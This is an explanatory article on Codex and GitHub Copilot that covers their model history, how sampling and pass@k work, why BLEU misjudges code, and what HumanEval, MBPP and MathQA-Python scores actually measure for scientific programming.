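# Codex and GitHub Copilot: what coding benchmarks measure and where the systems fail on scientific programming

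## What are Codex and GitHub Copilot?

Codex and GitHub Copilot are AI systems that write code from descriptions in ordinary language. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes Codex. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, sells Copilot. In 2021, Codex was a language model, and Copilot was a product that used a version of it. OpenAI withdrew the model in 2023 and in 2025 reused the name for an agent that opens files, runs programs and revises its own work. GitHub has kept the Copilot name but changed the models it uses.

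Codex and Copilot built their early reputations on short programming puzzles. Scientific programming also requires choosing the right numerical methods and conventions and making readable plots. To judge from a test how well either system does this work, readers first need to know which system was tested and what year it dates from.

### From a prompt to a program

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of spaces. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model therefore generates a program one token at a time, and the basic procedure never revises earlier tokens.

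Suppose the prompt is the first line of a Python function, with a comment asking for the standard deviation of a list of numbers. After writing `return`, the model assigns probabilities to the next token, such as 0.7 to `np`, 0.2 to `statistics` and 0.1 to `math` (the numbers are invented). The first leads towards NumPy, the usual package for numerical work in Python, whose standard deviation function divides by the number of values, n, by default. The second probably leads to `statistics.stdev`, which divides by n − 1. For the list 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7, 9, the NumPy program returns 2 and the other returns about 2.14. Both run without errors, but which one a physicist wants depends on whether the numbers are a whole population or a sample from one, which the comment doesn't specify.

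Since the software draws each token by lot, the same prompt can yield different programs on different runs. Each complete draw is a sample. A setting called temperature controls how widely the samples spread. The model gives every candidate token *i* a raw score *z_i*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities at temperature *T*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 above are the probabilities at *T* = 1, then at *T* = 0.2 the token `np` has a probability of 99.8 percent, and nearly every sample starts the same way. At *T* = 0.8 the probabilities are roughly 77, 16 and 7 percent, so a hundred samples will contain a fair number of each token.

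A low temperature is better for generating a single sample, and a higher one is better for generating many and keeping the best. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced Codex, measured this effect on a model with 679 million parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. The best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred samples when only one had to be right.

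Finding the right program among a hundred samples requires a check, usually a unit test, which is a small automatic test that a function returns the expected result for a given input. The NumPy program would pass a test that expects 2 for the list above, and the other program would fail it. Someone typing in an editor usually has no such tests and does not want to read a hundred suggestions, so Chen and colleagues tried ranking samples by the model's own probabilities. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token worked better than choosing at random. Ranking by the sum of the log-probabilities could do slightly worse than random, perhaps because each extra token lowers the sum, which favours short programs.

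A user can influence the output without changing the model by putting a few solved examples at the start of the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by continuing its training on a narrower set of examples.

### The Codex model of 2021

OpenAI made the first Codex by fine-tuning its general-purpose GPT language models, which had up to 12 billion parameters, on Python code. In May 2020, Chen and colleagues collected Python files from 54 million public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, which yielded 179 GB of distinct files, each under 1 MB. They removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters or digits, which left 159 GB. They trained the models for 100 billion tokens.

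Some of the model's limits follow from how it was trained. The training data lacked features that Python libraries gained after May 2020. Training also taught the model to predict code as people had written it, correct or not, and at this stage nothing checked whether the code ran.

The team expected Codex to perform better if it started from the general GPT models, which had already learned from so much English, but was surprised to find no improvement over training from scratch. Training did converge faster from the GPT models, so the team kept that approach. Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong together, and the GPT-3 vocabulary, built for prose, needed many tokens to represent blank space. The team therefore added tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths, which cut the number of tokens needed to represent code by about 30 percent.

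Codex was a family of models from the beginning, the smallest with about 12 million parameters. On code held back from training, prediction error fell in proportion to *N* to the power −0.13, where *N* is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger had about 26 percent less error. A variant called Codex-S was fine-tuned further on correct, self-contained functions and was better than plain Codex at writing such functions. People usually quote the figure for the plain 12-billion-parameter model, which solved 28.8 percent of the short problems in OpenAI's HumanEval test with one sample each and 70.2 percent with a hundred.

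### Copilot, and the end of the first Codex

GitHub opened Copilot to outside programmers in 2021 as a technical preview. It was an extension for code editors such as Visual Studio Code and Neovim. According to GitHub's *Technical Preview*, the extension sent the comments and code a programmer had already typed to a GitHub service, which used them as a prompt for Codex to suggest single lines or whole functions.

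Copilot used what Chen and colleagues called "a distinct production version" of Codex, for which their paper gave no scores. Even in 2021, therefore, the published Codex results described Copilot only indirectly. GitHub had also added its own software to select what to send to the model and what to show the user.

Researchers and developers could call Codex directly from their own programs through OpenAI's API. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end this access. Its *Deprecations* page, a record of retired models, lists 23 March as the shutdown date for four Codex models. In an email to customers, which users copied into the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5-Turbo, a chat model, as the replacement. One user in the thread complained that the prompts in a finished product did not work with the new model.

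According to the same thread, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised researchers continued access after protests. OpenAI's record lists the strongest of the four models, `code-davinci-002`, a second time, with a shutdown date of 4 January 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) pointed out that nobody outside the company could download the model and run it themselves. It is now close to impossible for outsiders to repeat an experiment on the original Codex. Copilot continued after the shutdown because it was a product, and GitHub could replace the model inside it.

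### The name returns as an agent

OpenAI brought back the name Codex in 2025. It introduced Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's computer, on 16 April and a cloud-based agent called simply Codex on 16 May, according to OpenAI update notes reproduced in Visual Studio Magazine's *The return of Codex AI as an agent* (2025). The software developer Simon Willison (2025) counted four OpenAI products with the name by then and called the naming confusing.

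The new Codex shares little with the old one beyond the name. At launch it ran codex-1, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 adapted for software engineering. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), each task ran in its own isolated cloud environment, with the user's project already loaded. OpenAI (2025) trained codex-1 on real coding tasks by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, partly so that the model would run tests repeatedly until they passed.

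The larger change is that an agent can run and correct its code without a person carrying out each step. The Copilot of 2021 completed a line or a function in a single pass, and the programmer was the first to run the result. In a chat, the user asks for a program, runs it, pastes the error message back and asks again. In an agent, the software around the model, known as the harness, gives it access to files and a command line. When the model's output includes a request to run a command, the harness runs it, adds the printed result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the output contains no such request.

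In the standard deviation example, an agent with a unit test that requires 2 would get 2.14, see the test fail and switch to dividing by n. Without that test, the agent would see no error to correct, because both programs run cleanly. It can write its own test, but it would base that test on the same vague comment.

Results also depend on what the harness permits. The first version of the agent had no internet access while it worked, although Willison noted that it could download the packages it needed during the setup step before a task. From 3 June 2025, users could turn internet access on. That change alone could have allowed a scientific job that fetches a dataset partway through to succeed in June after failing in May.

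### Which Codex, which Copilot?

Since then both products have changed models every few months. In September 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex and said it would regularly update the model under the same name. An older edition of OpenAI's *Codex Models*, from the GPT-5.2 period, listed nine models for the agent. Users could choose among them on a local machine, but cloud tasks ran only on GPT-5.1-Codex. Two people using Codex in the same week could therefore have had different models without noticing. By May 2026 the example setting in *Codex Models* was GPT-5.5, and users could also connect the agent to models from other companies.

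In September 2026, OpenAI also updated the Codex harness with GPT-6 Astra to speed up computer use, where the system operates other programs on screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new harness and model together finish tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, but that figure does not separate their effects. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI released two successors on 17 November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra for demanding professional work and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday use. Both went into Codex the same day.

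Copilot lets users choose from several companies' models, and the selection changes often. In April 2026 GitHub's *Supported models* listed 21 entries, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, along with two that GitHub described as fine-tuned versions of OpenAI models. An automatic setting picks one for users who do not choose. The same document lists 17 models with retirement dates between 23 October 2025 and 15 April 2026. GitHub removed GPT-5-Codex from Copilot in February 2026, five months after the model's release. GitHub (2026) added Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, and it added GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (GitHub, 2026). The cheaper Copilot Pro plan includes the Anthropic model but neither of the new OpenAI ones. The selection also depends on where people use Copilot. In May 2026 GitHub removed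 all of Google's Gemini models from Copilot's chat on the web (GitHub, *Updates to available models in Copilot on web*, 2026).

A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, harness and settings on a particular date. The Codex model available through the API in 2022 wrote its answer in one pass and could not run it. A wrong plot from that model is very weak evidence about an agent running GPT-6.2 Astra, which can execute the plotting script and, if the harness allows it, look at the image. Likewise, a good result for today's agent does not show that an editor suggestion nobody has run deserves the same trust. The same OpenAI models have been available in both Codex and Copilot since November 2026, but a comparison of the two products on the same model would still compare their harnesses.

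Some weaknesses may well persist in every new model. A request that doesn't specify whether to divide by n or n − 1 is as incomplete for GPT-6.2 as it was for the 2021 model. A newer system might ask or state its assumption, but this has to be tested on that system. If a study names only "Copilot", without a model or date, readers can't tell what it tested.

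## How does a benchmark turn generated code into a score?

A coding benchmark is a set of problems and a rule for marking the answers. Before Codex, researchers usually compared the text of a generated program with a reference solution, a program that the benchmark's makers treat as correct. Chen and colleagues instead ran the program and checked what it returned, which became the standard rule. Under this rule, the same model can score 38 percent or 78 percent, depending on how many attempts it gets and how the best one is chosen.

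### Why comparing text fails

The most common text measure was BLEU, which was designed to grade machine translation. BLEU counts how many short runs of words in the candidate also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of candidates that are too short. Scores range from 0 to 100, or from 0 to 1 in some papers. For translated prose, BLEU agrees fairly well with human judges.

Text similarity is a poor measure of whether code is correct, because a tiny edit can change a program's result and a completely different program can give the same result. Suppose the reference for the standard deviation problem is `np.std(x)`. The candidate `np.std(x, ddof=1)` is almost the same text, but it divides by n − 1 and returns 2.14 where the reference returns 2. A handwritten loop that divides by n also returns 2, but BLEU scores it far below the wrong candidate because it shares hardly any text with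 the reference.

*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) describes a model that was asked to join the strings 'a', 'b' and 'c' into one. It answered `set(['a','b','b'])`, which scored 48 even though it joins nothing and gets the list wrong. In the same study, 12 developers graded short Python answers from 0 to 4. When two models' scores were less than five points apart, none of the six text measures could reliably predict which model the developers preferred. Researchers had been claiming progress based on even smaller differences.

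Chen and colleagues saw the same problem in Codex's own output. They plotted the BLEU scores of its correct and incorrect programs for four randomly chosen problems, and the two groups overlapped heavily. *CodeBERTScore* (2023) reports the rank correlation between BLEU and passing the tests in four programming languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the correlation was 0.48 for Java, 0.39 for Python, 0.25 for JavaScript and 0.11 for C++.

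*Beyond BLEU* (Näumann, Keidel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a model that reconstructs readable code from compiled programs. For programs compiled without optimisation, the reconstructions that behaved correctly and those that didn't had the same average score, 0.77, on the usual form of BLEU.

Text measures still have some advantages over tests. Evtikhiev and Sokolov point out that somebody has to write tests for every new kind of task, and that tests give zero to a program that is nearly right. A developer would much rather fix an answer with one bad condition than one that misses the point. The criticism is fair, but BLEU's score of 48 for the useless answer above suggests that it is a poor measure of how close a program is to being right.

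### HumanEval

Chen and colleagues used a criterion they called functional correctness, under which a program is correct if it passes a set of unit tests. Earlier projects on translating pseudocode and converting between programming languages had already used it. The main argument for it was that programmers judge code this way, since teams usually require new code to pass tests before they accept it.

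HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems, written by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of GitHub, where people had already posted solutions to puzzles from many sources. For example, more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces. Each HumanEval problem has the first line of a function, a description in words (the docstring), a reference solution and an average of 7.7 tests. The model receives the first line and the description and writes the rest. The evaluators then run the tests on the generated code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because the code could damage the machine.

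One problem is to write a function that returns true if a number is prime. The description includes the example that 1 is not prime. The paper prints eight Codex samples, of which three are correct. Four of the five wrong ones look for a divisor between 2 and the number, and return true if they find none. For 1 there are no divisors to check, so they return true. These four programs are correct for every number from 2 up, but they score zero, the same as the fifth wrong sample, which contains only a placeholder.

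A wrong program can also be marked correct if none of the tests catches its error. HumanEval+, a later version of HumanEval with many more tests, revealed such programs.

### Pass@k

A model can write a different program each time it gets the same prompt, so testing one program per problem gives a noisy score. Chen and colleagues reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all of a problem's tests, averaged over problems. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate for a single attempt.

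The simplest way to measure pass@k is to generate k programs and see whether any of them passes, but the result varies a lot from one run to the next. The Codex team generated n = 200 samples per problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{problems}}{\text{mean}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick k items from n. The numerator counts the picks that contain only failed programs, so the fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all wrong.

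For example, a model might generate n = 10 samples for one problem, of which c = 2 are correct. If k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five of the ten samples, and 56 of those contain only wrong samples. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

Calculating pass@5 directly from the observed success rate gives a different answer. Two successes in ten is a rate of 0.2, so five attempts all fail with probability 0.8⁵, and pass@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. This would be exact if the model's true success rate were known to be 0.2, but 0.2 is only an estimate from ten samples, and the resulting errors in pass@5 don't cancel out on average. The table below assumes a true rate of 0.2, and therefore a true pass@5 of 0.67, and shows what an experiment with ten samples could find.

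| Correct samples out of 10 | Chance of this result | Estimator | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | about 1 | about 0.97 |
| **Average, weighted by chance** | | **0.67** | **0.59** |

The estimate from a single experiment can be too high or too low, but the estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Any five of ten independent samples are themselves five independent attempts, so averaging over all such picks introduces no bias. The shortcut is equivalent to drawing five samples from the ten and putting each one back before drawing the next, so it can count the same failure twice and tends to underestimate the score. This shortfall shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory using the shortcut could raise its score just by generating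 more samples. Chen and colleagues found that some shortfall remained even when n was more than five times k.

In the pass@k formula, n must be the number of separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that if n is the number of unit tests instead, a single program that passes 4 of its 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976, even though the program is wrong.

The score is also an average over problems that can differ widely in difficulty. The Codex paper shows three problems on which a single sample succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, so their average pass@1 is 36 percent. With a hundred samples, the first two are practically certain to be solved and the third has a 39 percent chance, which raises the average to about 80 percent. Most of the gain comes from the second problem, and the third is still more likely than not to go unsolved.

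### What Codex scored in 2021

Codex's 28.8 percent on HumanEval with one sample per problem compares with zero for GPT-3 and 11.4 percent for GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. The other well-known figures come from different settings:

| Model | Samples per problem | Who or what picks the answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1 | no choice to make | 28.8% |
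| Codex-S | 1 | no choice to make | 37.7% |
| Codex-S | 100 | the model's own probabilities | 44.5% |
| Codex | 100 | the unit tests | 70.2% |
| Codex-S | 100 | the unit tests | 77.5% |

(The paper's fuller results table has 72.3 percent for what looks like the same setting as the 70.2.)

OpenAI built the extra training problems for Codex-S from about 10,000 contest and interview questions and about 40,000 functions recorded while the tests of open-source projects ran. It discarded any problem that Codex could not solve in 100 attempts because it considered such problems either ambiguous or too hard. It also formatted the problems like HumanEval's, so the nine-point gain over plain Codex may partly reflect practice at this type of question.

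These scores are now out of date. By 2025 the best models had scored above 90 percent on the major benchmarks of the period, including HumanEval, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

### Who picks the right program?

With a hundred samples per problem, the same model scored 44.5 percent when the sample with the highest average log-probability was chosen and 77.5 percent when a problem counted as solved if any sample passed. Ranking by log-probability needs no tests, while Chen and colleagues describe the second method as selection by an oracle that knows the tests in advance. Ranking by log-probability achieved only about a sixth of the oracle's improvement over a single sample.

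Someone who wants the standard deviation of eight numbers can work out the answer by hand and discard the programs that disagree. A scientist with a new problem usually can't, because they are writing the program to find the answer. There may be a simpler case with a known solution, which is well worth testing, but a program can pass that test and still be wrong on the new problem. Without a correct test, a scientist who generates a hundred programs has no sure way to tell which, if any, are correct.

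Checking samples against even a few known answers can make a correct result much more likely. The Codex team also tested on APPS, a larger set of contest-style problems, each with three examples of input and output in its description. On the introductory problems, a single sample was correct 4.1 percent of the time. When the team generated 1,000 samples and kept only those that reproduced the three examples, a sample chosen from those was correct 22.8 percent of the time.

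A model can write the missing tests itself, and on HumanEval this works surprisingly well. *Parsel* (Zelikman, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, solved 67 percent of the problems with one sample and 81.1 percent when model-written tests helped choose among about 32. An oracle, which picks a correct sample whenever there is one, reached 82.3 percent with up to 64 samples, so choosing with the generated tests was nearly as good.

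Scientific code is harder to test. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave 15 recent models 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method for calculating how structures deform by dividing them into small pieces. The models had to write the programs and, separately, tests for them, without running anything. A test counted as useful if it accepted the reference program and rejected programs with known faults. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the best programs, with 87.1 percent correct, but on average only 49.9 percent of its tests were useful. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the best tests, 82.6 percent of which were useful. So the model that writes the best code may be a poor choice for checking it.

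Choosing among candidate programs without tests also remains hard. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026), which studies reconstructing source code from compiled programs, found that a random pick from 100 candidates did 16 to 33 percentage points worse than an oracle's pick, depending on the setting. On the programs taken from HumanEval, picking the candidate that agreed best with the others closed only about 15 percent of that gap.

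Each run of a coding agent ends in a single result. Jiang and colleagues argue that the relevant figure for agents is therefore the chance that a single run succeeds, because nobody runs an agent fifty times on the same job and picks the best output. Hamdi and colleagues also report a stricter figure, the chance that three runs are all correct. If three of five runs succeed on a task, any three runs must include a success, so pass@3, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds, is 100 percent. But only one of the ten possible groups of three consists entirely of successes, so the stricter figure is 10 percent. In Hamdi and colleagues' agent tests, Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 of 96.5 percent and got all three right 77.1 percent of the time.

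### Longer descriptions, lower scores

Chen and colleagues also tested how Codex handles descriptions with more steps. They wrote 13 simple text operations, such as "convert the string to lowercase" or "remove every third character from the string", each of which takes one line of Python. They chained several operations into one description and tested whether Codex's function carried out all of them. Each added operation cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. At a factor of 2.5, four more operations would reduce the pass rate to about one-fortieth of its original value.

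Each of these operations is easy, but the program has to carry out all of them, often in the right order. If it capitalizes every other letter and then converts the text to lowercase, the capitals are lost. The paper compares the model with a human programmer, who can chain any number of operations after learning to chain two.

Zelikman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a later Codex and a different method. They had the model write each operation as a separate function, then tried combinations of the versions. With five functions, two versions of each give 32 possible programs, though the model generates only as much code as for two. For longer chains of operations, this solved more problems than having Codex write 16 complete programs. The method needs a test to find the combination that works, so it doesn't help a user without one.

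Errors still build up over long jobs, although current agents do far more at each step. According to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents that worked through a series of requests on the same software project failed 3 to 6 percent of the requests. At those rates, an agent has a 29 to 54 percent chance of completing twenty requests without a failure. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code.

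The Codex paper also describes a weakness in applying operations to the right variables. In its example, the prompt describes a function that takes four numbers, x, y, z and w, adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of the four numbers. Codex's code adds 3 to y and subtracts 4 from x, but it leaves w unchanged and returns only z times w. For x = 5, y = 1, z = 2 and w = 6, the correct answer is 16, but Codex's function returns 12 with no error message.

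## What do MBPP and MathQA-Python test?

In August 2021, a month after the Codex paper, Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google published two more sets of Python problems in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* and tested their own language models on them. MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, contains beginners' exercises, most of them described in one sentence. MathQA-Python contains arithmetic word problems. The headline results, which people still quote, were 59.6 percent for MBPP and 83.8 percent for MathQA-Python.

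For both figures, a problem counted as solved if any of 80 attempts was correct. The 83.8 percent comes from a version of the word problems that doesn't use Python. Neither figure is a score for Codex.

### One sentence and three tests

Google collected MBPP's 974 problems from crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python. For each one, a worker wrote a description, a function that solves the problem and three tests. The tests are `assert` statements, which stop the program with an error if a condition is false. Google told the workers to make the descriptions clear enough that a person could write the program without asking questions. Workers could look things up online and did not have to test edge cases.

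The MBPP solutions are short, with a median of 5 lines, a mean of 6.8 and a maximum of 50. Austin and colleagues labelled 100 randomly chosen problems by topic, giving some more than one label. Of the 100, 58 were mathematical, such as calculating the volume of a sphere, 43 involved lists, 19 text and 9 integer sequences.

One problem is to check whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. In the tests, the correct output is `False` for 70 and 23 and `True` for 73, because 73 reversed is 37, and 2 × 37 − 1 = 73. Google's largest model solved it with a single condition, `n == 2*int(str(n)[::-1])-1`. The code converts the number to text, reverses it, converts it back and does the comparison.

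In most of Google's experiments, the prompt included the three tests used to grade the answer. The largest model solved only three more problems with all three tests in the prompt than with one. GPT-4 also gained little from tests beyond the first. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) reports that its single attempts solved 67.1 percent of MBPP with no tests in the prompt, 78.3 percent with one and 80.9 percent with all of them. The first test probably helps so much because it supplies details missing from the one-sentence description, such as whether the function should return a list or a string. Three small tests also miss some wrong programs. Austin and colleagues estimated that about 12 percent of the solutions they counted as correct would fail tougher tests.

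### Word problems with a numerical answer

MathQA-Python is a Python version of MathQA, an older dataset in which each word problem comes with multiple-choice answers and a short program in a special formula language. The Google team translated the programs into Python, ran them and kept only the problems whose program gave the declared answer, which removed 45 percent of them. Of the 23,914 problems that remained, the team used 19,209 for training, 2,822 for validation and 1,883 for testing.

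In one problem, two people start walking towards each other at 4 pm, at 2 and 3 km/h, from 15 km apart. When do they meet? The prompt also lists numbers from the question under names such as `n0` and `n1`. The largest model wrote the following program, to which the comments are an addition:

```python
n0 = 4.0          # starting time
n1 = 2.0          # speed of the first walker
n2 = 3.0          # speed of the second walker
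n3 = 15.0         # distance between them
t0 = n1 + n2      # the gap closes at 5 km/h
t1 = n3 / t0      # so they meet after 3 hours
answer = n0 + t1  # 4 + 3 = 7
```

The evaluators compare the final number with the stored answer, 7. The difficulty is in the English, where the model has to work out that the speeds should be added and that the answer is a time of day, not a duration. The program is three steps of arithmetic, with no loop, library, data file or plot. It doesn't handle clock times either, so if the walkers had set off at 11 pm, it would give 14 instead of 2 am.

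Checking that a program gives the declared answer doesn't show that the question makes sense. One training problem describes a class of 15 biology students and 10 chemistry students and asks for the probability that two students picked at random are one maths student and one chemistry student. The reference program returns 0.5, which is the probability of picking one biology student and one chemistry student. The class has no maths students, so a model that took the question literally would answer zero, which doesn't match the declared answer.

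### What the headline figures count

Google trained its models, which had between 244 million and 137 billion parameters, on web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. It did not specifically include source code files, and web pages that contained code made up only about 0.7 percent of the text. The models were therefore general language models that had learned some Python, whereas OpenAI had fine-tuned Codex on Python code.

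Austin and colleagues got the 59.6 percent by giving the 137-billion-parameter model a few solved examples in the prompt and generating 80 programs for each of 500 test problems, so it is a pass@80 score. In a similar run with three solved examples, the model solved 58.4 percent of the problems, but only 16.8 percent of its programs passed. A user who took the first suggestion would have been wrong about five times out of six. Since all the passing programs belong to the solved problems, about 29 percent of the attempts at a solved problem succeeded on average, but many solved problems had only one or two correct programs out of 80.

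The score also depended on which solved examples were in the prompt. One set gave about 60 percent, and many others gave far less. Failed programs sometimes copied a data structure from an unrelated example. Counting a problem as solved if any of the sets worked raised the score to 66.4 percent.

Fine-tuning on 374 MBPP problems added about 10 percentage points for most model sizes, but the gain seems to have been much smaller for the largest model. *CodeRL* (2022), using results obtained from the Google team, gives the largest model's fine-tuned score as 61.4 percent.

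Fine-tuning made far more difference on the word problems, probably because there were about fifty times as many training examples. In the scores below, a problem again counts as solved if any attempt was right.

| Parameters | Python, few-shot | Python, fine-tuned | Formula language, few-shot | Formula language, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 12.5% | 74.7% | 16.5% | 79.0% |
| 68 billion | 22.3% | 79.5% | 16.8% | 82.8% |
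| 137 billion | 33.4% | 81.2% | 16.7% | 83.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 83.8 percent as the result for MathQA-Python, but the full results show that this is the score for the formula language. The Python score rose from 33.4 to 81.2 percent. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (2024), a review of the field, lists the paper's 79.0, 82.8 and 83.8 percent as single-attempt scores on MBPP, but both the dataset and the number of attempts are wrong.

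Even the correct 81.2 percent is weak evidence that a model can solve new problems. Ni, Inala and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions* that many questions in the training and test sets were the same question with different numbers. If the two walkers start 20 km apart instead of 15, for example, only one number in the program changes. A model that has seen the question in training can reuse the old program instead of solving the problem.

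Ni and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Google's largest, partly on correct programs it had generated itself. On the original test it solved 77.6 percent of the problems with one attempt and 84.7 percent with 80, more than Google's largest model. The team then removed repeated questions and split the rest so that no template appeared in both training and evaluation. On this version, the small model solved 11.7 percent with one attempt and 28.2 percent with 80. The filtered training set was only about a third as large, which may explain part of the drop, but the size of the drop still suggests that the high scores came mostly from familiar templates.

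### What Codex scored

Codex's results on MBPP come from outside researchers, who tested the versions that OpenAI sold through its API. These may not have included the 12-billion-parameter model in the Codex paper. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI, when asked, did not formally confirm the models' sizes or training. The closest match is probably `code-cushman-001`, which *StarCoder* (2023) describes as a 12-billion-parameter model and the first one behind GitHub Copilot. It scored 33.5 percent on HumanEval with a single attempt per problem, against 28.8 percent for the model in the Codex paper, so the two were probably not identical.

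Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, tested three Codex models on MBPP. The table sets their results beside those of Google's largest model.

| Model | Problems | One attempt | Any of 80 or 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 137 billion parameters | 500 original | about 17% | 59.6% |
| Google, 137 billion parameters | 100 hand-edited | 31.9% | 79% |
| `code-cushman-001` | 427 hand-edited | 45.9% | 79.9% |
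| `code-davinci-001` | 427 hand-edited | 51.8% | 84.1% |
| `code-davinci-002` | 427 hand-edited | 58.1% | 84.5% |

Google's model had 80 attempts per problem and the Codex models had 100. The Codex prompts contained only the description and the first line of the function, with no solved examples or tests. Google's 59.6 percent also comes from the unedited problems, so the Codex results are not directly comparable with it. On hand-edited problems, Google's model and the smallest Codex model solved about the same share when they had many attempts. With one attempt, the Codex model was right much more often, even though its prompt contained less help.

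Other experiments support these figures. *MultiPL-E* (2022) measured 60.3 percent for a Codex model on MBPP, where Chen, Zhang and colleagues had measured 58.1. It also found MBPP easier than HumanEval in 51 of 57 combinations of model and programming language. In *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (2022), Shi, Fried and colleagues ran 25 programs from `code-davinci-001` on one test input for each of the 500 original problems, then submitted the program whose output agreed with the most others. That program was correct 58.2 percent of the time, about as often as Google's model produced at least one correct program in 80 attempts. The method needs a test input but not the correct answer, so it is more realistic for a scientist than using the tests to choose a program.

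Comparisons between papers are less reliable. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey, collects single-attempt scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. The scores range from 42.4 to 73.5 percent, depending on how researchers prompted the model to plan its program. An MBPP score reported without its set-up could therefore be off by 30 points.

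Ni and colleagues also tested Codex on MathQA-Python, with four solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. Codex solved 6.0 percent of the problems with one attempt and 42.0 percent in 80 attempts, compared with 33.4 percent for Google's largest model, which also had four examples. On the filtered version, which removes the repeated templates, Codex's scores fell only slightly, to 5.0 and 40.0 percent, because it had not trained on those templates.

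As on HumanEval, Codex's chance of success varied widely between problems. If its average of 6 percent applied to every problem, 80 attempts would solve more than 99 percent of them, so Codex must have had almost no chance on more than half. Ni and colleagues noticed that Codex's attempts varied more than those of the fine-tuned models, which helps when there are 80 tries and a way to check them.

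### Clearer questions, higher scores

Some of the crowdworkers' problems were poor. One asked for the number of squares in a rectangle without saying what counts as a square. Others had the function take a list and its length as separate arguments, or round a result in a way that only the tests revealed. Austin and colleagues inspected and corrected part of the dataset, producing 426 hand-checked problems (the later release has 427).

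They then compared the original and edited versions of 100 problems. They had changed the description in 56 and the tests in 30. The largest model solved 63 percent of the original problems and 79 percent of the edited ones, where, as before, a problem counted as solved if any of 80 attempts succeeded. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 35 to 45 percent, nearly matching the 48 percent that a model more than eight times its size scored on the original problems.

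Most of the gain came from better questions, though some was chance. The largest model solved 16 problems in the edited version but not in the original, and none the other way round. About two of those 16 had not been edited. The team examined 15 problems in which only the description had changed, and 11 of the new descriptions had more detail. One of these problems had originally left out that a nested list must be flattened before adding up its numbers.

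Some of the corrected tests had required exact equality between decimal numbers. Computers store most decimals approximately, so in Python 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, and a correct program can fail a test for exactly 0.3. The editors changed these tests to allow a tolerance of one part in a thousand. They also removed special requirements, such as using a particular Python feature. Removing these requirements makes the edited set fairer but a little easier, since many real programming jobs involve them.

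### Hints from a person

Austin and colleagues also tested whether people could guide the largest model to a correct program. They chose 50 of the edited problems, including ten that the model had been unable to solve without help, and let participants reply to its code with up to four one-sentence hints. With one attempt and no hints, the model solved 30 percent of the problems. One hint raised this to 55 percent, and four hints raised it to just over 65 percent. One hint helped more than giving the model five attempts.

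The hints worked best on missing details and small slips. One problem asked for a count of the most common words in a dictionary, but only the tests showed that the function should return the top four, in descending order. The model missed this, but a participant noticed it and told the model. The model usually fixed forgotten imports after one hint. It struggled when asked to go back to an earlier version, and this got worse as conversations grew longer.

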